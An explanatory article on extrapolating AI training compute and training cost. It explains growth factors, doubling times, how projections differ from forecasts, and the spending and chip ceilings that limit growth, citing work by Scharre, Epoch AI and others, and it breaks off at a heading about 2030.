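# Straight-line projections of AI training cost and compute: why they are conditional extrapolations and not predictions

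## What training compute and training cost are, and what a projection of them claims

Developers train AI models by running very large numbers of calculations on specialised chips. For about a decade, both the number of calculations and the cost of training the largest models have grown exponentially, and researchers often extend that growth into the future to see how large and expensive later models would be. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published such a projection in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* in March 2024. Scharre (2024) wrote that the figures show how cost and compute would grow if both "were to continue on their current trajectories" and are "not intended as predictions".

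The caveat matters because some of the figures would be absurd as predictions. Extending Scharre's line to 2036 gives a cost of $8 trillion for a single training run, about a third of the annual output of the United States. Scharre does not expect anyone to pay that, and writes in the same report that current trends are not sustainable.

### Training compute and training cost

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

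Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the operations per second each chip actually delivers and by the training time in seconds. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 58 days, or about 5 million seconds, and each delivers 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The total is 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Developers often keep the number secret, so many recent values are outside estimates.

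Most projections concern frontier models. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. Some projections also use effective compute, which adjusts training compute upward because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations.

Training cost needs a more careful definition, because chips keep much of their value after a training run ends. A developer who buys $300 million of hardware and trains one model on it has not spent $300 million on that model. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, therefore charge a model only with the value that the hardware loses during the final training run, plus the energy. They assume that a chip loses value as newer chips offer more computing speed per dollar, so that after one year it is worth about 72% of its price. For a run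 much shorter than a year, their formula comes to this:

training cost ≈ (value of one chip at the start) × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 + energy

Chip-hours are the number of chips times the hours they run, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of decline that leaves 72% of the hardware's value after twelve months. The invented run above takes 13.9 million chip-hours. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cables, is worth $30,000 at the start, the hardware part of the training cost is about $15 million, compared with $300 million to buy the hardware.

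The gap is just as wide for real models. Cottier and colleagues put the training cost of GPT-4 at $40 million and the purchase price of the hardware behind it at $800 million. Training cost estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average. Neither the $40 million nor the $800 million includes the experiments and failed attempts before the final run, or staff costs, which made up 29% to 49% of total development cost in the four models the team studied in detail. Scharre thought that a frontier model of that generation could cost around $100 million with earlier runs and experiments included. Unless labeled otherwise, training cost here means the narrow measure, which is lost hardware value plus energy for the final run only.

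### Growth factors, doubling times and logarithmic charts

A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies each year. If training compute starts at X₀ and has a growth factor of g, it is X₀ × gᵗ after t years. The table starts with the invented run of 10²⁵ FLOP and gives the size of each new run over four years at a growth factor of 5.

| Years from start | Training compute (FLOP) | Height on an ordinary chart | Power of ten |
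|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 cm | 25.0 |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 cm | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 25 cm | 26.4 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 1.25 m | 27.1 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10²⁷ | 6.25 m | 27.8 |

On an ordinary chart, the early years are too close to zero to make out and the last one runs off the page. A logarithmic chart plots the power of ten instead, so each step up the axis means ten times as much. The last column rises by the same 0.7 every year, so it forms a straight line on this chart, which is why the projection is called a straight-line projection. The line can mislead by suggesting steady and rather modest progress, when in the fourth year of the example the developer adds 500 times the compute of the original run.

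Doubling time is another way to express the same rate. For a constant growth factor g, the doubling time is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months, where ln is the natural logarithm. A factor of 5 gives 5.2 months.

That is also the current rate. The 5 November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of headline figures, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. It puts the growth of training cost at 3.5× a year, which works out to a doubling every 6.6 months. Cost grows more slowly than compute because price-performance, the computing speed per dollar of hardware, keeps improving.

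A growth factor also needs a stated period and set of models. Cottier and colleagues found that training cost had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, based on 41 models that were in the top ten for compute when they were released. That is well below 3.5×, and extending the two rates for several years gives very different totals.

### What a projection leaves out

Written out in full, a straight-line projection is one conditional sentence:

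If the growth factor stays g for the next T years, the value in year T is X₀ × gᵀ.

A projection starts from a value, X₀, and multiplies it by a growth rate, g, for each year it covers. Both inputs are estimates, and a bad estimate of either makes the projection wrong. A halt in growth does not make it wrong, because the projection only states what follows if growth continues at that rate. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP growing 5× a year becomes 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP after three years. That would still be true if every developer stopped building larger models next month, but it would not help predict the size of the next model.

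A forecast has to deal with the "if". The forecaster wants the probability of some outcome X, for instance that the largest training run three years from now exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP, and growth can take many different paths between now and then. It may hold its rate, slow down, stop or speed up. The forecaster gives each path a probability, asks how likely X would be on that path, and adds up the products:

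P(X) = sum over all paths of P(path) × P(X given path)

The example below returns to the run of 10²⁵ FLOP, with only three possible paths and invented probabilities. P(X given path) is strictly between 0 and 1 because the largest single run can use far more or less compute than the trend implies. Scharre notes that GPT-4 used ten times the compute of the median large model of its time.

| Growth factor | Compute after three years (FLOP) | P(X given path) | P(path), forecaster A | P(path), forecaster B |
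|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 5× | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 7× | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Forecaster A puts the chance of passing 10²⁷ FLOP at 51%, and forecaster B puts it at 27%. Both accept the projection that compute growing 5× a year would pass that mark. They differ only in how likely they think each growth path is, as listed in the two P(path) columns.

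Someone who publishes only the projection gives one row of this table and leaves P(path) blank. A reader who takes the line for a prediction assigns a probability of 1 to constant growth and 0 to every other path, usually without noticing. It would be just as wrong to treat the blank as 0 and dismiss a projection because its author declined to call it a prediction.

The shaded bands around many projections don't account for the chance that the growth rate will change. Scharre, for example, draws a 95% band around the cost line, based on a doubling time between 7.3 and 13.5 months. That range reflects uncertainty about how fast costs have been growing, and the band assumes the pace will hold. Scharre lists the absence of sudden jumps in spending, hardware or algorithms among the assumptions that may be incorrect.

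### Projection, scenario, forecast and target

Demographers, climate scientists and budget offices draw the same line between projections and forecasts. In writing about AI, two further kinds of statement often get mixed in with them. Here is one sentence about compute in each form:

- Projection: "If the largest training run grows 5× a year from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, it will reach 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP in July 2027."
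- Scenario: "Suppose AI progress disappoints, and developers finish the computing clusters now under construction but stop raising their investment after that; then 61 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030."
- Forecast: "There is an 81% chance that a US organisation will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027."
- Target: "Our company wants to train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028."

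A scenario is also conditional, but its condition is an account of causes, and authors usually publish several scenarios to mark out a range. *Scenario forecasting*, from the online textbook publisher OTexts, notes that a scenario may have a low probability and still be worth planning for. The sentence above paraphrases the "conservative" case in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The "aggressive" case in the same study, with a $1 trillion computing cluster by 2030, leads to 528 such models.

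The forecast comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collected probability estimates from many forecasters. In September 2025 it asked whether a US or non-US entity would train an AI model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027 (*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). The rules, set in advance, required a model published by 31 May 2027 and evidence of its compute from the developer's own statement or, failing that, an estimate by Epoch AI. In mid-December 2025 the consensus was 81% for a US organisation and 55% for a non-US one, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. The projection in the list starts from Grok 4 and, at 5× a year, crosses 10²⁷ FLOP after one doubling, in December 2025. The deadline was almost a year and a half after that date, yet the forecasters still gave a 19% chance that no US organisation would meet it.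 That seems reasonable, since growth might slow and Grok 4 might have been above the trend to begin with, as GPT-4 was.

A target is a goal, which OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* defines as what "you would like to have happen". It adds that people too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic. A forecaster should treat a company's announcement of a huge future training run as evidence about its intentions.

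Published work does not always separate projections from predictions. Epoch AI's study of model counts has a "median" scenario that extends historical trends to 2030, which makes it a projection, but the study also calls the result a median prediction. That term has some basis, because the scenario includes judgement about which path is likely. Epoch AI lowered the investment figures after finding that they implied an unreasonable demand for electricity, and compared them with the personal forecasts of 13 staff members.

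More often, the "if" is dropped within a sentence or two. Cottier and colleagues write that the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 "if the trend of growing development costs continues", and the same sentence then describes what this means for who can afford frontier models. Someone who quotes only the second half omits the condition and presents the projection as a forecast.

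Many researchers make both kinds of statement. Scharre calls further growth likely in the near term and says that the exponential pace cannot last indefinitely. Epoch AI adds to its growth rates that the trends "appear set to continue through 2030". These are claims about P(path), though expressed in words. Multiplying by 5 cannot support them, because they depend on whether developers will have the money, chips and electricity to keep going.

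## How a straight-line projection is calculated and what sets its slope

A straight-line projection needs a starting value and a growth rate, which researchers get from records of models already trained. They choose a set of models, estimate the training compute or cost of each, fit a straight line to the logarithms of those estimates, and extend the line past the last data point. Extending the line only requires multiplying by the same growth factor each year. Published projections disagree mainly because of the earlier steps, where different choices of data can change a five-year projection by a factor of a thousand or more.

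### From a list of models to a line

The first step is to choose which models to include. Cottier and colleagues started with a database of 796 notable models and kept the 276 that were released between October 2015 and December 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. From these they took the 41 that ranked in the top ten for training compute on their release date.

Developers rarely publish the total compute of a training run, so researchers estimate it. OpenAI's May 2018 analysis, *AI and Compute*, explains two ways to do this, which can be illustrated with AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The first is to count operations. AlexNet's developers ran it through 1.2 million images 90 times. Running the model on an image once took about 0.75 billion multiply-add steps, each of which is two operations, and training takes about three times as much work as running the model.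 This comes to just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second is to multiply chip time by chip speed. AlexNet trained for five and a half days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second, and OpenAI assumed that they achieved a third of that peak. This also comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI found that the two methods often agree well, though it aimed only to be right within a factor of 2 to 3.

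The line has this form:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is training compute, t is the date in years, and b is the slope, the number of powers of ten by which compute grows each year. Regression software finds the values of a and b that bring the line as close as possible to all the points. The annual growth factor is 10ᵇ, and the doubling time is 3.61 ÷ b months. For example, a slope of 0.7 means that compute grows 5× a year and doubles every 5.2 months.

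Most studies put an interval around the slope by refitting the line many times. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) drew 1,000 random samples from their list of models, allowing repeats, and fitted a line to each sample. They also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to account for errors in the estimates. Their interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting slopes. Such an interval is wide when a few models strongly affect the slope.

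To extend the line, the researcher applies one formula:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/d)

C₀ is the starting value, d is the doubling time, and t is the time since the start, in the same unit as d. This formula is the earlier one, X₀ × gᵗ, with a doubling time in place of the growth factor.

The starting value, C₀, determines which models the projection describes. Starting from a point on the fitted line gives a projection for a typical model in the sample. Scharre started from GPT-4, which used far more compute than the median large model, so the resulting projection is for the most expensive model at each date.

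### How much of the growth is money

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the number of operations that each dollar buys. The growth factors therefore multiply in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

In Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, training cost grows 3.5× a year and price-performance grows 1.49× a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2×, close to the measured 5× annual growth in compute. The match is partly luck, because the periods differ. The compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023, and Epoch's dashboard gives no period for cost. Price-performance has also grown unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to more than half of new spending. A researcher who measured it only over the flat period would have attributed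 almost all the growth in compute to higher spending.

Comparing two models gives a similar result. In Epoch AI's table of training costs, GPT-3 (May 2020) cost $2 million for 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and Grok 4 (July 2025) cost $500 million for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute rose about 1,600-fold while cost rose 250-fold, so a dollar bought roughly 6.5 times as many operations in 2025 as in 2020, which is growth of 1.44× a year.

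On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the current slope and better hardware for the rest. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to higher spending.

Growth in compute can also be split into physical parts. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI found that chip speed grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and the length of training runs 1.53×. Those three factors multiply to 3.6, but compute grew 4.2× a year in the same data, because developers disclose different details about different models and each growth rate therefore comes from a slightly different set of models. When Epoch AI used only the models for which it knew all three quantities, the product was 4.3.

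### A worked example: training cost to 2030

Few developers publish what a training run cost, so Scharre derived the cost trend from the identity above. The compute of large models was doubling every 7.0 months and price-performance every 25.2 months. Dividing one growth factor by another is the same as subtracting doublings per month:

1/7.0 − 1/25.2 = 0.1429 − 0.0397 = 0.1032 = 1/9.7

Training cost was therefore doubling every 9.7 months. Scharre took $50 million as the cost of GPT-4 in 2022, which was Epoch AI's estimate at the time. From 2022 to 2030 is 96 months, or 9.9 doublings:

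$50 million × 2^(96/9.7) ≈ $48 billion

Scharre rounds this to $50 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other years, using the central doubling time and both ends of the 95% interval. The last column shows training compute, starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and doubling every 7.0 months.

| Year | Cost, doubling every 13.5 months | Cost, doubling every 9.7 months | Cost, doubling every 7.3 months | Training compute (FLOP) |
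|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $170 million | $280 million | $490 million | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | $1.1 billion | $3.6 billion | $15 billion | 8.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | $7 billion | $50 billion | $450 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 2033 | $40 billion | $600 billion | $14 trillion | 1.0 × 10³¹ |
| 2036 | $280 billion | $8 trillion | $400 trillion | 3.5 × 10³² |

The interval of 7.3 to 13.5 months for the doubling time of cost reflects uncertainty in both the compute trend and the price-performance trend. In powers of ten per year, compute grew by 0.516 and could plausibly have grown 0.118 faster. Price-performance grew by 0.143 and could plausibly have grown 0.040 slower, which would also make cost grow faster. Scharre combined such margins by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the standard formula for independent errors. Here that gives 0.125, and adding it to the central cost slope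 of 0.373 gives a doubling every 7.3 months. Nearly all of the margin comes from the compute trend, so better data on chip prices would barely narrow the interval.

An error in the growth rate compounds because the projection applies it again every year. The costs projected from the two ends of the growth-rate interval differ by a factor of 3 in 2024, about 65 in 2030 and more than 1,000 in 2036. An error in the starting value has much less effect. If the true cost of GPT-4 was twice the estimate, every later figure doubles, but the relative error doesn't grow. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that cost ran from $30 million to $90 million. At the central growth rate, those values lead to $29 billion and $86 billion in 2030, still a factor of 3 apart.

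The same band looks much narrower as a range of dates for reaching a given cost. Scharre's line passes $20 billion in 2029, the fast version in 2027, and the slow version in 2032. Cost grows so fast that even a large error in the amount shifts the date by only a few years, so a projected date can often be more useful to a policymaker than a projected amount.

Scharre names three sources of uncertainty: the starting cost, the past rate of growth, and how far future growth will resemble past growth. The band covers only uncertainty in the past rate, so the cost can easily fall outside it if the trend changes. If cost had followed the central line until 2025 and then stopped growing, it would be about $650 million in 2030, less than a tenth of the band's lower edge. Scharre's alternative projection, in which growth slows gradually, gives $4 billion in 2030, also below the band.

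### Why studies of compute growth disagree

Since 2018, researchers have published doubling times for training compute that range from under four months to about ten months. The last column of the table shows how much compute would grow if each rate held for five years.

| Study | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 200,000× |
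| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 1,700× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 67× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten at release | 2010–2024 | 5.0 months | 4,200× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 3.7 months | 77,000× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top five language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 3,100× |

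OpenAI selected results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to make an estimate. Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that taught itself the board game Go. An extreme value changes the slope of a fitted line more at the end of a series than in the middle, and AlphaGo Zero's compute was extreme enough to make OpenAI's line much steeper. Starting the series at AlphaGo Zero makes the line flatter instead. Sevilla and colleagues describe a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. His conclusion and OpenAI's look irreconcilable, but both depend heavily on AlphaGo Zero.

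Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 models going back to 1952 and found that compute had doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months after that. They also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning with the original AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute started far above the rest and then doubled only about every ten months. They found that either the longer period or the separate treatment of the large models was enough to explain why their results differed from OpenAI's.

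The ten-month figure was uncertain, though. It came from 16 models, its interval ran from 7.7 to 17.1 months, and Sevilla and colleagues warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. They had picked out the large models by eye and then set a cutoff to match, at 0.76 standard deviations above the average compute of the time. In 2024, Epoch AI switched to a simpler rule, counting a model as large if it was among the top ten by compute at release. On the same data, covering 2010 to May 2024, the old definition gives growth of 3.7× a year and the new one 5.3×. Over five years, the change in definition alone raises projected compute by a factor of six. Using any number of top models from five to twenty gives growth between 5.1× and 5.5× a year.

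A slope can also be steep because the models it is fitted to were catching up with larger ones. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5× a year from June 2017 to May 2024. At the start of that period, language models were small compared with the largest systems in other fields. They caught up around mid-2020, when GPT-3 came out, and the compute of the largest language models then grew about 5× a year. Extending the 9.5× rate assumes that the catch-up growth continues, even though language models have already reached the frontier.

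The choice of period also matters because past growth does not form a perfectly straight line. Epoch AI found that a line with one bend fitted frontier models better than a straight line in every one of its resampled datasets. The bend came around 2018, and growth afterwards was 4.2× a year, or 3.3× if AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master are included. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early developers could scale up quickly because their experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, and that runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

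A long period gives a precise estimate of a growth rate that may be out of date. A researcher who wants the current rate might therefore use only recent models, but having fewer data points makes the estimate less precise. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4× a year for notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. Over five years, the lowest rate in that interval gives total growth of about 8×, and the highest gives more than 200,000×.

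The best basis for projecting the largest future runs is the group of models at the frontier since about 2018 or 2020, because it avoids both the catch-up phase and the distortion from the Go systems. Compute for these models grew roughly 4× to 5× a year. Epoch AI recommended the same range in 2024, and the 2026 figure of 5× is at its upper end. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of about 1,000 at 4× a year and about 3,100 at 5×.

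### The slope of training cost

Cost estimates depend on one more set of assumptions because researchers must put a price on the hardware. Cottier and colleagues priced it in three ways.

The team's main method uses the narrow definition of training cost, which is the value the hardware loses during the final run plus the cost of energy. The team collected 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 types of hardware. When they had no price for a complete server, they assumed it cost about 1.64 times as much as its chips. They then added 23% for the network that connects the servers. Google doesn't sell its own AI chips (TPUs), so the team assumed a value of about $5,000 per chip, between the estimated cost of making one and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. For energy, they multiplied the electricity that the servers and cooling would use by the average industrial price.

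The cloud method is much simpler. It multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider, usually at the rate for a three-year commitment.

The team applied the full-development method to four models, GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, which was Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They assumed that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning raise total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run, with a median of 2.2. They then added research staff pay, which they estimated from the list of contributors. GPT-4 had 284 contributors, and the team assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of full-time hours on it.

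Each component's share of the cost depends on which costs the method includes. For the final run alone, AI chips make up 44% of the cost on average, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. For full development, computing hardware makes up 47% to 64%, staff 29% to 49% and energy 2% to 6%. Energy is a small part of either total, so doubling electricity prices would not move the cost line much.

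Individual cost estimates are rough. Cottier and colleagues consider their main method accurate within a factor of three or four for models trained on ordinary AI chips, and within a factor of five for those trained on TPUs. For OPT-175B, Meta's logbook records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, while the cloud method gives $1.5 million and the main method $700,000.

The slope is more reliable than the individual values, because an error that affects all models equally moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. The main method and the cloud method therefore give similar growth rates, 2.4× and 2.5× a year, even though the cloud costs are about twice as high. Changing the assumed rate at which hardware loses value shifted the costs by 10% to 15% but left the growth rate about the same. An error does tilt the line if it affects only some models. Removing the models trained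 on TPUs left 22 models and raised growth to about 3× a year.

Published intervals for the 2.4× figure differ. The latest version of the paper gives a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×, from 41 models. The May 2024 version by Cottier and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a June 2024 summary that counted 45 models, gave the same interval. The newer interval is narrower partly because a 90% interval is narrower than a 95% interval from the same data.

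The gap between 2.4× a year and the 3.5× a year on Epoch AI's dashboard changes the projection far more. Over five years, growth of 2.4× a year multiplies cost by 80, and growth of 3.5× multiplies it by 525. Starting from Grok 4's $500 million in July 2025, the projected cost for July 2030 is $40 billion at the lower rate and about $260 billion at the higher one.

Most of this gap comes from the compute trend. Scharre divided compute growth of 3.3× a year by price-performance growth of 1.39×. The result was a cost doubling time of 9.7 months, or 2.4× a year, so in 2024 this calculation matched the direct fit by Cottier and colleagues. The same division with the dashboard's figures of 5× and 1.49× gives 3.4×. The dashboard's compute figure is higher because its trend starts in a later year and covers only the top language models.

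Neither rate is clearly the right one for the future. The 2.4× estimate has a published method and interval, but its data end in 2023. The 3.5× estimate is newer and fits the current compute trend, but the dashboard gives no interval for it. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, cost rose from $40 million to $500 million in 2.3 years, or about 3× a year, which is between the two. Epoch AI's pages also differ. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) implies 2.8× a year in its title, while the text that accompanies the cost table still says 2.4×. Running a cost projection at both 2.4× and 3.5× would show whether its conclusion depends on the choice of rate.

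### Final run, full development and hardware purchase

The starting value of a projection depends on which cost it describes. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million for the final training run, $90 million for the hardware used throughout development (excluding staff pay), and $800 million to buy the hardware. At the same growth rate, a projection that starts from $800 million is twenty times higher in every year than one that starts from $40 million. At 2.4× a year, cost takes about three and a half years to grow twentyfold, so two people who mean different things by "cost" can disagree by that long about when a model will reach $1 billion.

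Training cost and hardware purchase cost can grow at different rates. If a developer trains for twice as long on the same cluster, the training cost doubles and the purchase cost stays the same. As training runs get longer, training cost should therefore grow faster than purchase cost. Cottier and colleagues tested this and found that training cost had grown 2.4× a year and training time 1.2× a year, which implies that purchase cost should have grown 2× a year. Their direct estimate was 2.5×. They attributed the difference to the different models in each calculation.

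Full development cost would grow faster than final-run cost if developers spent a growing share of their compute on experiments. We can't tell from the available data whether they do, because the estimate covers four models and assumes the same range for all of them. Staff costs add to the uncertainty because, although their share barely changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the team cautions against assuming the same of later models.

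Company-wide spending differs from the cost of training a model, though news reports often mention the two together. An item dated 18 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Those totals include computing power for serving customers as well as for research and training. They show that money is available for large runs, but anyone who reads them as the cost of a model will overstate that cost many times over.

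### Missing disclosures and reinforcement learning

Data have become sparser for recent models, which matter most to a projection. Only one model in Epoch AI's cost table, Grok 4, came out after August 2024. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Other developers may have trained larger models without publishing enough for an outside estimate. If the most secretive developers also train the largest models, the largest known run falls behind the actual largest, and the fitted slope is too low.

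Researchers fill gaps in the data with assumptions. If a developer has not said how long a training run took, Cottier and colleagues assume about 33 days, the median of the known values, to work out when training began. Estimates can also change after publication. In February 2024, according to Scharre, Epoch AI put Gemini Ultra at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95% interval from 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's table now lists 5 × 10²⁵. A revision of that size hardly affects a line fitted to forty models, but it can shift the whole line when there are few models and the revised one is the most recent.

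Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what counts as training compute. The model makes many attempts at a task, which takes computing power, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Epoch AI notes that most of the training compute for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master went into simulated games that produced data to learn from. Researchers have to decide whether to count those games, which may change the total enormously. GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in Lyzhov's analysis, but about 480 times as much in Epoch AI's current table, because the figure for AlphaGo Zero is now only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The change could reflect a narrower definition that leaves out the simulated games, or an ordinary correction.

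The same problem now affects language models. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train such models partly with reinforcement learning. For an older language model, a researcher could estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. For a reasoning model, the researcher also needs to know how many attempts the model made during training and how long they were, and developers rarely publish either number. Estimates that leave out the attempts will understate recent growth. If researchers include them for new models but not for old ones, some of the measured growth will come from the change in method. Either way, the slope would change even if developers were scaling up at the same rate as before.

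## How long the growth can last before money, chips or power run short

A straight-line projection can show the latest date by which growth must slow, even if nobody believes the projection. A training run can't cost more than the whole economy produces or use more chips than exist. If the line crosses one of those limits in 2030, growth has to slow by then. That conclusion is a prediction, although it comes from a conditional projection. Growth may stop years earlier for some other reason.

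### Time left before a ceiling

Call the ceiling K. A straight-line projection reaches it when X₀ × gᵀ = K, so the time left is:

T = ln(K ÷ X₀) ÷ ln g

Suppose the most expensive training run costs $1 billion and nobody will pay more than $100 billion. If the cost grows 3.5× a year, it will reach that limit in ln 100 ÷ ln 3.5, or 3.7 years. Raising the limit tenfold, to $1 trillion, adds only 1.8 years. The table shows the years left from $1 billion at both published growth rates for training cost.

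| Ceiling | Years left at 2.4× a year | Years left at 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| $100 billion | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| $1 trillion | 7.9 | 5.5 |

A very rough guess at the ceiling is therefore often good enough. Whether the ceiling moves matters more. If it rises by a factor of h each year, g ÷ h replaces g in the formula. Economic growth of 3% a year barely changes the answer, which goes from 3.7 years to 3.8 in the $100 billion example. But the supply of AI chips has been growing about threefold a year, and a ceiling that rises that fast can make the time left several times longer.

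### The deadlines of 2018 and 2022

In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling about every three and a half months, which is tenfold growth in just under a year. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) calculated how long anyone could afford this. Computing prices were falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

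Carey started from roughly $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before the final run. The final run would have cost $35 million at Google's public cloud prices, and Carey guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that. Carey put the ceiling for a private company at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. The ceiling for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share the country had once spent on the Manhattan Project.

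Companies could then sustain the growth for about 3.5 to 4.5 more years and the government for 5 to 6. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add 3 to 4 years, which gave Carey an outer limit of ten. He called these figures upper bounds and said the trend could end sooner if AI research proved less useful than people hoped. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional committee that he expected five more years of the same growth. Carey thought this bold, since by then no company could pay for it.

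These deadlines depend heavily on the growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues later found that training compute doubled about every six months. At that rate, and from the same $10 million start, the cost reaches $200 billion in about 8 years if computing prices fall tenfold every 12 years. It takes about 12 years if prices fall tenfold every 7 years and specialised chips add three years to the total, and about 18 years if prices fall tenfold every 4 years and specialised chips add six.

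Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, returned to the faster OpenAI trend. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Extended to the end of 2021, the trend implied a training run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost more than $450 million at Google's cloud prices. From there the projected cost passes that of famous public projects within three years:

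| Comparison | Cost | Date the trend passes it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | All US output for a year | June 2026 |

These dates assume that computing prices stay constant, as they roughly had since 2017. The projected cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubles every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubles every two years. Even very fast progress in chips would therefore delay that point by less than a year.

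Compute on this trend doubles 3.5 times a year, while chip performance per dollar doubles only once every two years. Training cost therefore still doubles three times a year, and reaching any spending ceiling takes only about 17% longer than it would if performance per dollar stayed constant. Cheaper chips help more when compute grows more slowly. In Epoch AI's current figures, compute grows 5× a year and performance per dollar 1.49×, so reaching a ceiling takes about a third longer.

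Lohn and Musser also calculated when chip supply would become too small to sustain the trend. They estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and found that by December 2025 a single training run on the trend would need all of them for three years. Their supply estimate was far too high. It implied 28 million chips a year from Nvidia alone, but Nvidia reportedly shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*. The error hardly affects their argument, because with a tenth as many chips the date would be only eleven months earlier.

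A bigger weakness was that Lohn and Musser started from the cost of a model on the trend line, when real models were already below it. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the line implied for its release date. They noticed this and suspected that growth had begun to slow. Their calculation showed that growth could not stay at OpenAI's rate for long, but slower growth could continue well past 2026.

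### What the world could support by 2030

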